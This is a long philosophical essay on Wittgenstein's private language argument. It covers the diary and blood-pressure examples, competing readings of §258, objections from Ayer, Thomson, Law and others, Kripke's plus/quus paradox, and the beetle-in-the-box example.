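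The diarist's other answer is that he means the sensation he named "S" on Monday. This assumes that he succeeded in naming something on Monday, which is what he has to show.

### The remembered timetable

The diarist will probably feel that he can simply remember what he did. In §265 Wittgenstein compares this to looking up a word in a dictionary that exists only in the imagination. An objector replies that we sometimes check one memory against another. For example, if I am unsure when my train leaves, I may try to picture the page of the timetable.

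Wittgenstein replies that picturing the timetable helps only if I remember it correctly. If I could not test my mental image, it could not confirm my first memory of the departure time. I would be like someone who buys several copies of the same morning paper to check that its reports are true.

The railway company printed a timetable, so the traveller's mental image of the page either matches it or does not. When the diarist tries to picture Monday's connection between "S" and a sensation, his image can be right or wrong only if he made such a connection in the first place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry says that a memory, accurate or not, must be *of* something, and that remembering cannot create that thing.

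### The blood-pressure gauge

A note normally has a function, but Wittgenstein observes in §260 that the "S" in the calendar so far has none. In §268 he compares a private definition to a gift from one hand to the other. My right hand can put money into my left and write a deed of gift, and my left hand can write a receipt, but none of the practical consequences of a gift would follow.

In §270 Wittgenstein imagines a use for "S". The diarist discovers that whenever he has a particular sensation, a manometer (a pressure gauge) shows that his blood pressure is rising. He can now report the rise without using the instrument. There is also now a difference between being right and seeming right, since he may write "S" on a day when his blood pressure has not risen, and his doctor could tell him so.

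This success does not help the defender of a private language, because the meaning it gives "S" is public. Suppose the diarist regularly misidentifies the sensation, so that the feeling he takes to be the same each time is really different. As long as his blood pressure rises when he writes "S", this makes no difference. Wittgenstein concludes that we were only pretending to imagine a mistake. He compares the supposed mistake to a knob that looks as if it controls part of a machine but is only an ornament. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, "S" could mean "the sensation of my blood pressure rising" or just "blood pressure rising", and the diarist could teach either meaning to his doctor.

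McGinn disagrees with readers who conclude that for Wittgenstein the sensation has nothing to do with what "S" means. Wittgenstein asks what reason we have to call "S" the name of a sensation here, and suggests that the reason may be the way the sign is used in this language-game. McGinn thinks he might have in mind, for example, that it would make sense to ask how long S lasted, how intense it was, or whether the diarist was pretending. "S" can therefore be the name of a sensation, but its meaning does not depend on an inner act of recognition that could go wrong while everything else went on as before.

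In §271 Wittgenstein extends this to the word "pain". He imagines someone who cannot remember what the word means and keeps applying it to different things, but who still uses it just as we all do. Wittgenstein compares the supposed failure of memory to a wheel that turns without moving anything else, and is therefore not part of the mechanism. His example of the beetle in the box, in §293, develops the same thought.

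### The argument in steps

We can now write out the argument as follows:

1. Nobody but the speaker could understand the words of a private language, so these words cannot get their meaning from natural expressions of sensation or from words that other people understand.
2. The only other way for them to get a meaning is by private ostensive definition.
3. A sign has a meaning only if there is a difference between using it correctly and merely seeming to oneself to use it correctly.
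4. A private ostensive definition does not establish any such difference.
5. So the words of a private language would have no meaning, even for the speaker.
6. So there cannot be a private language.

Wittgenstein did not set his remarks out like this, but each step has a source in the text. The first comes from §§243 and 256, the second from §258, and the third from §§202 and 258. The third step is plausible because a sign that was correct whenever I felt like using it would give no information about the things I applied it to. The argument depends most on the fourth step, and Wittgenstein's readers disagree about his reason for it.

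### Three readings of the diary

For many years the usual explanation was that nobody can check the diarist's entries. On Tuesday he can compare his sensation only with his memory of Monday's, and he can test that memory only against other memories of the same kind. With a public word, he could ask someone else or go and look. McGinn quotes several philosophers who read §258 in roughly this way, including Norman Malcolm, who concluded that a feeling of confidence must show itself in behaviour against which we can check the words "I feel confident". On this reading, every word for a sensation needs public criteria. Critics have replied that memory is no more reliable with public words, and that an entry could be correct even if nobody could check it.

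The British philosopher Anthony Kenny thought that this explanation is wrong about what the diarist has to remember. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenny pointed out that §258 is about remembering the connection between the sign and the sensation, which is the *meaning* of "S". The danger is therefore that by Tuesday the diarist will have forgotten what "S" means, not that he will recognise the wrong sensation. According to Kenny, if the diarist could misremember his own definition, he does not really know what "S" means.

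Kenny seems to read §258 correctly, but the conclusion he draws is too strong. I know what "sepia" means, although I might misremember it tomorrow. Knowing something requires me to be right about it, but it doesn't require that I could never be wrong. The entry makes this objection and adds that Kenny, like the philosophers he criticises, assumes that the diarist gave "S" a meaning on Monday and then worries about whether the diarist can retain it.

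On the entry's own reading, the diarist never defined "S" on Monday, so he has no definition to remember on Tuesday. Even with a perfect memory, he would recall only that he had settled nothing about how to use "S". McGinn similarly argues that the diarist's act of attention does not determine a technique for using the sign. She takes the wider lesson to be that we cannot define a word for a sensation just by looking inwards.

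This third reading fits the text best. It explains why Wittgenstein begins in §257 with a child genius who names his own pain. Wittgenstein asks what the child has done in naming it, and the child's memory is not in doubt. The reading also explains the remarks that follow the diary example. In §260 Wittgenstein says that "S" has no function. In §262 he asks how someone who defines a word privately resolves to use it in a certain way, and whether he invents the technique of using it or finds it ready-made. These remarks would be strange if the diarist's only problem were that he could not check his entries.

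The gauge example supports the same conclusion. If the diarist had only needed a check, the gauge would have supplied it, and "S" could have named his private sensation. But Wittgenstein says that once we have the gauge, it no longer matters whether the diarist recognised the sensation correctly.

The timetable example is harder to fit in. Wittgenstein says in §265 that justification consists in appealing to something independent, and he complains that the diarist cannot *test* his mental image. This sounds much more like the first reading. McGinn thinks he has changed the subject by this point, having finished with private languages in §262 and turned to whether private samples help us to understand our ordinary word "pain". That is possible, but the example also makes sense without a change of subject. If the railway company burned every copy of the timetable, the traveller could no longer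 test his image of the page, but the image would still be correct or incorrect. So the lack of a test cannot by itself explain why we are unable to talk about "correct" in the diarist's case. The explanation must be that there was never anything, like the timetable, for his image to match.

Munz also thinks the diarist's problem lies in fixing a rule, not in memory or in following the rule. In his slightly different version of the diary over several days, she defines "S" on the first day, later mistakes another sensation for S, and so introduces a new rule without realising it. This concedes too much to the diarist, because she can mistake another sensation for S only if something already settles which sensations are S, and in that case her first definition would have worked.

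### Impossible or meaningless?

Philosophers also disagree about what the argument is meant to establish. The conclusion of the numbered version is that there cannot be a private language. As Munz notes, Malcolm took Wittgenstein to be arguing by *reductio ad absurdum*, which means showing that a supposition leads to an absurdity. On this reading, we would know that no one could have a private language just as we know that there is no largest prime number.

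But we have to understand a claim before we can call it false, and Wittgenstein usually accuses philosophers of talking nonsense rather than of saying false things. In 1998 Gordon Baker, in contrast to his earlier commentaries on the *Investigations*, asked whether the idea of a private language is, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "nonsense masquerading as an important possibility".

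In a 2007 book, the Oxford philosopher Stephen Mulhall distinguished two readings of these remarks. On the substantial reading, a private language fails to meet Wittgenstein's conditions for words to make sense. On the resolute reading, Wittgenstein sets no conditions. He asks his opponent what he means by "a language that only I can understand" and helps him look for an answer. The diary in §258 is one attempt, but it gives the phrase no meaning. The gauge in §270 is another, but it leads to a language that other people can understand. On this reading, we only thought we understood the phrase, so it doesn't describe anything that human beings are unable to do.

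Mulhall prefers the resolute reading, although he accepts that the text can support both. Some remarks do favour it, such as §374, where Wittgenstein warns against describing the matter as if there were something one *couldn't* do. David Stern thinks the conflict was in Wittgenstein himself, who wanted to expose philosophical theories as nonsense but also felt their attraction. Wittgenstein wrote in §133 that the real discovery is the one that lets him stop doing philosophy when he wants to. According to Rhees, he later said of this, "But that's a lie; I can't."

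The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry suggests that we may not have to choose between the substantial and resolute readings, since on either one we fail to make sense of a case in which someone speaks a private language. But the choice affects what Wittgenstein has to defend. On the substantial reading, he needs a reason to believe premise 3, a general claim about what it takes for a sign to have a meaning. On the resolute reading, he needs no general claim, but he can answer only opponents who try to explain what they mean by a private language and find that they cannot.

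## Does the argument against a private language succeed?

In 1954, a year after the *Investigations* came out, A. J. Ayer and Rush Rhees debated at a symposium whether there could be a private language. Ayer thought there could, and Rhees disagreed. Philosophers have added objections and replies ever since. Most of the objections concern two premises of the argument. The first is that a sign has a meaning only if there is a difference between using it correctly and merely seeming to. The second is that a private ostensive definition does not establish any such difference.

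How much an objection damages the argument depends on why we think the diarist fails. On what we can call the no-check reading, he fails because nobody could ever check his entries. On the no-definition reading, he fails because on Monday he never settled which sensations "S" applies to, so his later entries can be neither right nor wrong.

### Ayer on recognition

The traveller who is unsure when his train leaves can test his memory of the timetable by looking at it. Ayer pointed out that the traveller must then recognise the figures on the page. If he distrusts his eyes he can ask the guard, but then he has to recognise the guard's words. However many checks he makes, he must eventually recognise something without checking it further. Ayer held this view for the rest of his life. Yang (2001), in *Privacy, Individuation, and Recognition*, quotes a later version, in which Ayer says that "everything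 hangs in the air" unless we can straightforwardly identify at least one thing. Ayer saw no reason why the diarist could not recognise a sensation as directly as the traveller recognises a figure in the timetable.

The American philosopher Robert Fogelin made a similar objection in 1976. A traveller who compares his memory with the timetable has to judge that they match, and perhaps they only seem to match. So a doubt strong enough to defeat the diarist would defeat the traveller too, and we would have to give up public language along with private language.

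Yang replies that Ayer treats the traveller as if he examined his senses one at a time. In practice we rely on our eyes, memory, neighbours and instruments together, and we trust them because what we do with their help usually succeeds. Yang fairly describes how people come to trust their memories, but this does not answer Ayer, because the traveller who catches his train must still recognise that it is the right one.

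It is better to accept Ayer's point that checking has to end in recognition, as Wittgenstein himself seems to have done. In a passage from the 1930s that Yang quotes, he says that he knows a sheet of paper is the same white as yesterday only by recognising the colour. But there must be something to recognise. The figure 7 had a shape and a meaning before the traveller looked at the page, so he can recognise it correctly or mistake a 1 for it. On the no-definition reading, the diarist has nothing comparable to recognise, because nothing yet settles which sensations are S.

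Ayer's objection is therefore serious for the no-check reading but does not affect the no-definition reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly answers that the worry about public language arises only if Wittgenstein's argument relies on doubts about memory.

### Crusoe and the berries

Ayer also asked his audience to imagine a Robinson Crusoe who has been alone on his island since infancy. According to Hacker's account of the exchange in *Robinson Crusoe Sails Again* (2010), Ayer thought that such a person could surely invent words for the plants and animals around him, and asked why he should not also invent words for his sensations. Rhees argued that he could do neither, because someone who had always been alone could not follow a rule.

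In a June 1954 letter to John Wisdom, which Munz quotes, Rhees argued that Ayer's Crusoe might make the sounds "Where did I put the pen?" but would not be asking himself a question, because asking questions gets its sense from what people do with one another. Rhees thought that other people must speak the speaker's language, though the speaker need not talk to anyone.

This seems too strict. Suppose Crusoe scratches a cross on every bush whose berries have made him sick, and looks for the cross before he picks any more. One day he notices that he has marked a harmless bush by mistake, and he rubs the cross out. It would be odd to insist that the cross means nothing just because nobody else has used it. Rhees could say that Crusoe is merely behaving in a regular way, and Wittgenstein remarked that a thrush does not follow a rule when it repeats a phrase in its song. But Crusoe corrects his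 marks in light of their purpose, and we have no reason to think the thrush does anything similar.

In his manuscripts, Wittgenstein imagined a caveman who speaks only to himself and uses simple drawings to work out what to do. According to Munz, Hacker found no doubts in these manuscripts about whether a solitary person could follow rules, but Rhees remembered that Wittgenstein had become more hesitant about the caveman by 1945.

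But Ayer can be right about Crusoe and still be wrong about private language. The encyclopedia entry *Private Language Problem* distinguishes the claim that nobody could use a word whose meaning no one else could understand from the claim that nobody could have a language after a lifetime of isolation. Neither claim implies the other. Although no one else understands Crusoe's cross, a visitor who watched him pick berries could come to understand it.

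The same is true of his words for sensations. If Crusoe treads on a thorn, he cries out and limps, and if he makes a special mark on the days when his foot hurts, the visitor can learn what that mark means. Hacker notes that over the following decade it became clear that Wittgenstein had meant something else by a private language, namely one whose words for sensations have no connection with the behaviour that expresses those sensations.

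Garrett, in *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, is not satisfied with this answer. He says that if Crusoe speaks a language, this is because of facts about Crusoe and his world, not because a visitor might learn it. He adds that we beg the question if we assume that only a language others could learn allows for a difference between being right and seeming right.

Garrett is right about Crusoe, but a follower of Wittgenstein can agree with him. The cross has a meaning because Crusoe uses it in gathering food, and the visitor can learn that meaning by watching him do so. The diarist's sign has no such use in anything he does. A defender of a private language would have to describe something that gives the sign a meaning and that nobody else could find out about.

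### Thomson's charge of verificationism

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1964 that the argument relies on verificationism, the view that a statement has a meaning only if someone could find out whether it is true. She was discussing Norman Malcolm's version. *Wittgenstein on Representation, Privileged Objects, and Private Languages* (1983) summarises her account of it in three steps:

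1. A word for a kind of thing must have a rule for its use.
2. This requires a difference between following the rule and seeming to follow it.
3. This in turn requires that, when someone seems to follow the rule, it is possible to find out whether he really does.

Thomson objected to the last step. Few philosophers accept verificationism now, and it has simple counterexamples. Nobody will ever find out whether Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs when he died, but we understand the suggestion that he did.

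The 1983 paper replies that Malcolm needs only *some* way to distinguish following a rule from seeming to follow it, and that asking for this doesn't make one a verificationist of the traditional kind. Garrett, who rejects the argument on other grounds, also thinks this assumption is less demanding than it looks. It would be bizarre if the words of a language differed in meaning in ways its own speakers could never detect, even though there may well be truths about the world that nobody could ever discover.

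So the no-check reading depends on an assumption about verification, though perhaps only a modest one. On Anthony Kenny's reading, the diarist might forget what "S" means. This reading depends on a different assumption, that a person who knows what a sign means could not misremember its meaning.

The no-definition reading doesn't depend on either assumption. Even if the diarist could find out everything that happened on Monday, none of it would settle whether a throb in his elbow is S. The reading does depend on the claim that nothing else about him gave "S" a meaning.

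Garrett also doubts that every meaningful sign requires a difference between being right and seeming right. "I have a headache" is meaningful, although it hardly makes sense to say that someone only seems to himself to have a headache. But the premise is about using the *word* correctly. Someone who thinks "headache" means toothache will misuse the word, even if he is never wrong about where it hurts.

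### A diary with many signs

*Private Language Problem* points out that a private speaker could at least make slips, such as absent-mindedly writing "T" when he meant to write "S". But this would be a genuine mistake only if "S" was the right sign for what he felt, and he has not yet shown that any sign was right.

Garrett bases a more interesting objection to the argument on a suggestion by the British philosopher Crispin Wright. Wittgenstein's diary contains only one sign, but suppose the diarist names many sensations and looks for patterns among them. After some weeks, he notices that A, B and C always come in that order. One morning he writes "D", and then B and C follow. He decides that the first sensation must have been an A and corrects the entry. He seems to have discovered a mistake without relying on anything outside his own mind.

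This is a good answer to the claim that a private speaker could never check anything. It is less clear that the pattern gives the signs a meaning. The diarist could just as well have kept the "D" and concluded that the pattern has exceptions. An astronomer may face the same choice when a planet is not where her theory predicts, but the word "planet" already applies to some things and not to others. The diarist has found a pattern among A's, B's and C's only if something has already settled which sensations count as A's, B's and C's.

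Wright's diarist might answer that the signs get their meaning all at once, from their places in the whole pattern, as some philosophers believe the terms of a physical theory do. This seems to be the most promising defence of a private language, and §258 does not rule it out. But it gives up the idea that concentrating on a sensation gives a sign its meaning. It may also give up privacy. If "B" means whatever comes between A and C, someone who found the diary could work out the pattern and learn what "B" means. The diarist will want to object that this reader still wouldn't know what B feels like, but he would then have to show that what B feels like is part of what the sign means.

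### Law's prisoner

A prisoner in solitary confinement keeps a diary in which he writes "!" whenever he sees a rat. After several weeks, he wonders whether he has been marking the days with a rat or the days without one. He never wrote down what the sign meant, and he has nobody to ask. But if he goes on writing "!" when he sees a rat, he will be using the sign correctly, as he has all along.

Law (2025), in *A Short Introduction to Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument*, uses this example against the philosopher Hans-Johann Glock. Glock holds that a standard of correctness must be one we could use, at least in principle, to tell correct uses from incorrect ones. Law replies that a rule can determine what is correct without giving us any way to check. To follow the rule, the prisoner needs only the skill to use the sign reliably and as he originally intended.

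The prisoner example refutes the claim that a speaker must be able to check his own use of a sign. But Glock said only that a check must be possible "in principle", and a guard watching through the peephole could have worked out what "!" meant. Glock could therefore accept what Law says about the prisoner but deny that it applies to the diarist, whose entries no guard could check. He would then have to answer Thomson by explaining why the possibility of a check matters so much.

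The prisoner also knew the word "rat" before he went to prison, so his intention was definite from the start. The private diarist cannot appeal to his original intention, since we are asking whether he had a definite one.

A defender of private language might drop the intention and rely on the skill alone. One of the diarists in our earlier example was inclined to write "S" whenever he felt a dull throb. Perhaps that inclination is why "S" means dull throbs in his diary, whatever he was concentrating on when he first wrote it. But if "S" applies to whatever he is inclined to call "S", he can never be wrong. The defender could avoid this by counting only the inclinations the diarist has when he is rested and attentive, so that an entry he makes while drunk could be a mistake. This would be an alternative to private ostensive definition, and Wittgenstein does not discuss it in §258. Saul Kripke,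 whose reading of Wittgenstein we discuss later, argues against it.

### How did language begin?

Law also considers McGinn's version of the argument. In this version, naming a thing requires some preparation in a language, and a private speaker starting from nothing has no language in which to do it.

Law replies that people could not have started a public language just by pointing at things and naming them either. Public language must have begun in some other way, and Law asks why one person could not develop a private language in the same way, whatever it was.

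Wittgenstein offers the beginning of an answer. In §244, the child's words grow out of his crying and the way adults respond to it, and language in general could have grown out of shouts, warnings and working together. All of these involve behaviour that other people can see, which a private speaker has to do without. Other people are not essential, since Crusoe's cross grew out of looking for food, but Crusoe had a use for his sign.

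Could a private speaker have something to do as well? Imagine that the diarist can make certain throbs fade by turning his attention away from them, and that he uses "S" to remind himself which ones. The sign now has a part in a small inner practice. A follower of Wittgenstein will ask what makes these throbs the same kind each time, and the diarist can answer that they are the ones that fade. But the rest of us understand the description "the ones that fade", so here too the sign may have acquired a public meaning. Law's question shows that Wittgenstein's followers need to say more than that naming requires preparation, though it does not show that a private language is possible.

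### The red flower

The last version Law discusses comes from Peter Hacker. To tell whether today's sensation is S, the diarist has to call up a memory of the original S and compare the two. But he cannot pick out the right memory unless he already knows which sensations are S. The memory was supposed to explain how he knows what "S" means, but he needs that knowledge before he can use the memory.

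Wittgenstein uses the same kind of reasoning about ordinary words. Suppose someone asks me to fetch a red flower, and I find one by comparing the flowers with a mental image of red. I would then have to know which of my mental images is red. If I can recognise a red image without comparing it with anything, I can recognise a red flower in the same way, and I don't need the image.

Law turns this against Hacker, arguing that if people can recognise red flowers without comparing them with a sample, the private speaker can surely recognise S without one too. This is a convincing answer to the charge of circularity, but it has the same limit as Ayer's point about recognition. When I look for a red flower without comparing it with anything, picking a pink one would still be a mistake, because "red" already has a meaning. "S" may come to the diarist just as easily, but nobody has yet said what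 would make it the wrong sign.

Law concludes that none of the three versions succeeds, although he allows that there may be a good argument he has not found. He is right that it is not enough to say the diarist has no check or no sample. His objections to McGinn's version are less decisive, because the diarist still has to explain what he settled on Monday.

### What could God know about the diary?

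McDonough (2019), in *Wittgenstein's "Private Language Argument" and the Issue of God's Omniscience*, thinks the argument commits a fallacy, because it shows at most that human beings have no standard for the use of private words. An all-knowing God would know every sensation the diarist has, every state of his brain and every mark in his calendar. God would therefore know whether the diarist writes "S" when and only when he has sensation S, so there would be a right and a wrong use of "S" even if no human being could check the diary. McDonough adds that this is awkward for Wittgenstein in particular, who had great respect for the religious idea that God sees everything.

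Wittgenstein wrote, near the end of the *Investigations*, that if God had looked into our minds he could not have seen there whom we were speaking of. McDonough points out that this concerns only what God could learn by looking into our minds. It does not rule out God comparing the diarist's sensations with the diary entries.

But to know whether Tuesday's entry is correct, God would need to know both what the diarist felt and whether "S" covers throbs in the elbow. If the diarist never settled what "S" covers, there is no such fact for God to know, and McDonough himself accepts that an omniscient being cannot know facts that do not exist. When McDonough describes God as checking whether the diarist has "sensation S", he assumes that "S" stands for a definite kind of sensation.

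McDonough's God is more of a problem for the no-check reading, because God could check. But a defender could point out that a language God understands is not one that only the speaker can understand.

Madell (2017), in *Last Rites for the Private Language Argument*, objects to Wittgenstein's suggestion that the diarist might keep misidentifying his sensation while his predictions about his blood pressure stayed correct. Madell thinks this would break the principle that like causes have like effects. If the diarist had a different sensation each time, it should sooner or later have a different effect. His mistakes could stay hidden only if the connection between his sensations and the outside world kept changing, as if by a miracle, to make up for them.

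This would be a good objection if Wittgenstein had believed that such hidden mistakes occur, but he describes them to say that we were only pretending to imagine a mistake. Madell is right that real sensations have effects, and we should expect a man who confused a tickle with a burn to show it in his behaviour. But then other people can learn something about his sensations from that behaviour, so the word he uses for them need not be private.

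### Kripke's paradox

In 1982 the American philosopher Saul Kripke shifted the debate to Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules, which come before §243. He located the main argument against private language in those remarks. Zovko and Penava (2025), in *Private Language in Philosophical Investigations*, note that the philosophers Jaakko and Merrill Hintikka also found it there, in §§201 and 202. In §201 Wittgenstein states the paradox that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because we can interpret the rule so that any action agrees with it.

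Kripke's example is a simple sum. Suppose that a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that if she wants to use "plus" as she used it in the past, she should answer 5. He suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, which Kripke calls "quus":

- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
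- *x* quus *y* = 5 in all other cases

All her earlier sums involved smaller numbers, so every answer she has given fits quus as well as it fits plus. The suggestion that she meant quus is crazy, but Kripke asks which fact about her makes it false.

She might say that she was following a method, such as counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the lot. But she has only ever counted small heaps, and the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. She might say that she was always disposed to answer 125, but people are also disposed to make mistakes. A man who regularly forgets to carry the one still means addition, so we can't work out what he should say from what he is disposed to say. She might also search her mind for a special feeling of meaning plus, but even if she found one, she could not learn from it what to answer.

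If Kripke is right about dispositions, "S" cannot mean whatever the diarist is inclined to call "S". Counting only his inclinations when he is rested and attentive would not help, since a careful person can still make mistakes. Some philosophers think a better account of dispositions could answer this objection, and the matter is still open.

Kripke, speaking for Wittgenstein as he reads him, concludes that no fact about the woman makes it true that she meant plus. He then offers a solution that he calls sceptical because it accepts the sceptic's conclusion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he models it on David Hume's account of causes. Hume thought that we call one event the cause of another because events of the second kind regularly follow events of the first, not because we see a link between the two. Similarly, we are entitled to say that the woman means addition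 when her answers agree with the community's often enough. Nobody else could agree or disagree with the entries in a private diary, so we are never entitled to say that the diarist means anything by "S".

Ayer objected in 1985 that a community is only a collection of persons, and that if each of them takes orders about meaning from the others, nobody is giving any orders. He compared this to people "taking in each other's washing". The paradox also seems to return for the community, which has done only a finite number of sums as well. And as Garrett says, we want to allow that a whole community could go wrong in its use of a word. Kripke can reply that he has described when we may *say* that someone means addition, not what makes 125 the right answer, but he still has to accept that there is no fact about what anyone means.

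### Is the paradox Wittgenstein's?

Kripke did not insist that every detail of his account was Wittgenstein's own view, and many scholars deny that even the main idea is. In the next paragraph of §201, Wittgenstein says that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding. He says there is a way of grasping a rule that is *not* an interpretation, and we show it in what we call following the rule and going against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Kripke's reading would also make the diary unnecessary, because the need for community agreement would have ruled out a private language before we reach it.

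Kripke's argument also faces a philosophical objection. He looks for something in the woman's mind that determines what she should do in every future case, fails to find it and concludes that there is no fact about what she means. McDonough replies that Kripke should have concluded only that meaning does not need a magical fact of this kind. There are plenty of ordinary facts, such as that she learned arithmetic at school, checks her change in shops and would be embarrassed if someone pointed out that she had answered 5 to a sum like this. Kripke would say that the sceptic can reinterpret all of these. Wittgenstein seems to reply that the possibility of a strange interpretation gives us no reason to doubt what she means.

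### Can a lone speaker follow a rule?

On Kripke's view, we can say that Crusoe follows rules, provided that we apply our own tests to him and so, in a sense, take him into our community. We cannot say this of someone considered entirely apart from any community.

Pears, in *Man as the Measure*, his review of Kripke's book, asked whether Crusoe's use of his words might have changed without his noticing. It might have, since he could gradually begin to put his cross on bushes whose berries are merely sour, and nobody would be there to tell him. But communities also change the meanings of their words without noticing. English speakers once used "meat" for food of any kind, and they stopped without ever deciding to.

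Malcolm came to defend the community view, which holds that language and rules require a group of people who share them. Gordon Baker and Hacker opposed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that they may have disagreed less than they thought. Chess is essentially a game for two, but a person can play against himself as long as most chess is not like that. Language could be essentially social in the same way, with Crusoe as a rare exception. This would not help the private diarist, though. A visitor could find out whether Crusoe is marking the right bushes, but no visitor or community could tell whether the diarist is using "S" correctly.

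### The weakest and strongest conclusions

At a minimum, the argument shows that nobody can give a sign a meaning *merely* by concentrating on a sensation and producing the sign. Even Law allows that it may show that a language cannot begin with such an act alone. This conclusion refutes Russell's claim that acquaintance with a thing is all we need to understand its name, but it does not rule out a private language that begins in some other way.

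The strongest conclusion that philosophers still defend is the strict community view, which says that nobody could follow a rule unless other people shared the practice. The example of Crusoe's berries makes this hard to believe. Wittgenstein's own conclusion is weaker. He holds that a language only its speaker could understand is impossible, or that the idea of one makes no sense. To establish this, his followers have to show that nothing could take the place of the ceremony in §258, including a pattern of sensations or a reliable inclination. They have good replies to each substitute suggested so far, but no general proof that none could work.

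Garrett tries to reach this conclusion without the diary, using an idea of the philosopher John Cook. If a man has the same build as his father, we do not say that he has a second build, which his father could never have. Cook thought that headaches are like builds. If he is right, there are no sensations that only one person could have, and a private language would have nothing to refer to. But we can see a person's build, whereas a son might have the same headache as his father and still be unable to tell that his father has it. This matters because Wittgenstein defined a private language in terms of what only the speaker can *know*. So Garrett's argument also needs the claim that one person can know about another's headaches, which a sceptic about other minds would deny.

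The sceptic can accept the weakest conclusion, agreeing that "pain" is a public word he learned from other people, and still believe that each of us uses it to refer to something nobody else can inspect.

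## Does "pain" refer to something inner?

In §293 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein gives a famous example of a word that seems to refer to something nobody else can inspect. He imagines that everyone has a box with something in it, which they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and each person says he knows what a beetle is only by looking at his own.

Everyone might then have something different in his box, the contents might change all the time, and some boxes might be empty. If "beetle" still had a use in these people's language, Wittgenstein says, they would not use it as the name of a thing. Whatever is in the box "cancels out", like a factor on both sides of an equation.

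In the analogy, the boxes are minds and the beetles are pains. The man by the playground and the child both say "It hurts" after a fall and hold the sore place, and a nurse would clean both their knees. All of this would be the same even if what the child has were nothing like what the man has, or if it changed from day to day.

### What follows from the beetle?

Wittgenstein's conclusion begins with "if". He says that the object drops out as irrelevant *if* we understand words for sensations "on the model of 'object and designation'", that is, as labels attached to things. We can turn this into an argument about pain:

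1. If "pain" is the name of a private object, that object makes no difference to what "pain" means.
2. What people feel does make a difference to what "pain" means.
3. So "pain" is not the name of a private object.

Section 293 contains only the first step. A reader who stops there and still thinks of sensations as private objects will conclude that sensations have nothing to do with the meaning of "pain". George Pitcher read Wittgenstein roughly this way in 1964. John Cook replied a year later that Pitcher had mistaken an absurd consequence of the opponent's view for Wittgenstein's own view. Peter Hacker also reads the beetle example as showing that the opponent's view leads to absurdity.

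Alan Donagan proposed a middle position in 1966. He thought Wittgenstein accepted that a pain is a private accompaniment of the behaviour that expresses it, and dismissed only its inner character as irrelevant. On this view, two people both have toothache if each has something dreadful that would naturally make them clutch their jaws, whether or not the two things are alike. David Stern doubts that Wittgenstein wanted to replace old theories with new ones, which gives us reason to be wary of finding any theory of reference here.

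Schroeder (2018), in *Wittgenstein and His Legacy*, illustrates the first step with a visit to the doctor. If people's experiences differed dramatically but nobody could find this out, the differences could not affect how patients describe their ailments. An entirely private occurrence would therefore be irrelevant to the meaning of our public word "pain". This result depends on a model of sensations that Schroeder thinks Wittgenstein rejects, so Schroeder can accept it without concluding that it doesn't matter whether anything hurts.

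Cook's reading fits the text better than Pitcher's, because Wittgenstein protests in §304 when accused of treating the sensation as a nothing. It also fits Wittgenstein's earlier thinking about perception. *Wittgenstein on Sensation and Perception*, a review of Michael Hymers's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes how Wittgenstein briefly accepted talk of "sense-data" as a way of saying how things look, without supposing that sense-data exist in addition to physical objects. He soon rejected even this, because it tempts us to treat statements about sense-data like statements about physical objects and to ask how a person is related to his sense-data, as though he were looking at objects in a room. *On Siamese Twins and Philosophical Zombies* likewise takes Wittgenstein's target to be items that exist independently of any natural expression. Our sensation words can still refer,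 but not to such items.

The first step is weaker than it looks, though. The people in the story might use "beetle" to mean "whatever is in your box". A man with an empty box would then be wrong to say he had a beetle, so it would matter whether the box contained something, but not what. Wittgenstein rules this out by saying that the thing has no place in the language-game, "not even as a something". But he is describing how these people use their word, and a believer in private objects can reply that we use "pain" differently.

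### Neither a something nor a nothing

In §304 an objector asks Wittgenstein to admit a difference between pain-behaviour with pain and pain-behaviour without it. Wittgenstein replies, "What greater difference could there be?" The objector complains that Wittgenstein still keeps concluding that the sensation is a nothing. "Not at all," Wittgenstein answers. "It is not a *something*, but not a *nothing* either!"

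Wittgenstein resolves this apparent contradiction by explaining what he means by "something". He concluded only that a nothing would do just as well as a something about which nothing could be said. In §294 he mocks this kind of something by imagining a person who says that a man *has* something, but that it might be money, debts, or an empty till. So he is denying that a pain is an object we can pick out before we have any way of talking about it. A pain can still affect us without being such an object, just as a debt can ruin a man without being an object in his pocket.

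McDowell (1989), in *One Strand in the Private Language Argument*, accepts much of this but thinks Wittgenstein put it badly. McDowell takes Wittgenstein's target to be the idea that our judgements about experience rest on a bare "given", something that reaches us before we apply any concepts to it yet still justifies what we say. A bare given could not justify anything, because only something that already has conceptual structure can be a reason for a judgement. But we can give up the bare given and still call a pain a something, so Wittgenstein did not need to deny that it is one. This seems right, and his memorable remark has made his view sound more mysterious than it is.

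### Is Wittgenstein a behaviourist?

Philosophical behaviourism is the view that statements about people's minds are really statements about what they do, or would do in various circumstances. It was popular when Wittgenstein was writing, and his beetle example seems to support it. Lecture notes from the University of Liverpool introduce the example with the point that it is hard to see how anyone could teach words for private states, but easy to see how mental words could be taught if having a mind is a matter of observable behaviour.

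In §307 Wittgenstein anticipates the objection that he is "a behaviourist in disguise" who believes that everything except human behaviour is a fiction. He replies that if he speaks of a fiction, it is a *grammatical* fiction. The fiction is the private object that we invent because we assume that "pain" must work like "chair". In §306 he says he has no reason to deny that there are mental processes, since denying that a mental process of remembering has just taken place would mean denying that anyone has remembered anything.

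In §308 Wittgenstein explains why he seems to deny mental processes and states. We first talk about them and leave their nature undecided, because we expect to learn more about them one day. He compares this first step to the decisive move in a conjuring trick, which the audience thinks quite innocent. When we call remembering a process, we already liken it to something such as digestion, which we can learn more about by examining it. When the comparison breaks down, anyone who rejects it appears to be denying that people remember things.

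This trick fools both the behaviourist and the dualist, who thinks the mind is non-physical. The dualist puts the process in a special medium, while the behaviourist looks for it, finds only behaviour and concludes that there is nothing else. Schroeder points out that, for Wittgenstein, the dualist makes the difference between mind and body too small rather than exaggerating it. The dualist thinks of feelings as things like tables and chairs, except that they are in a private room.

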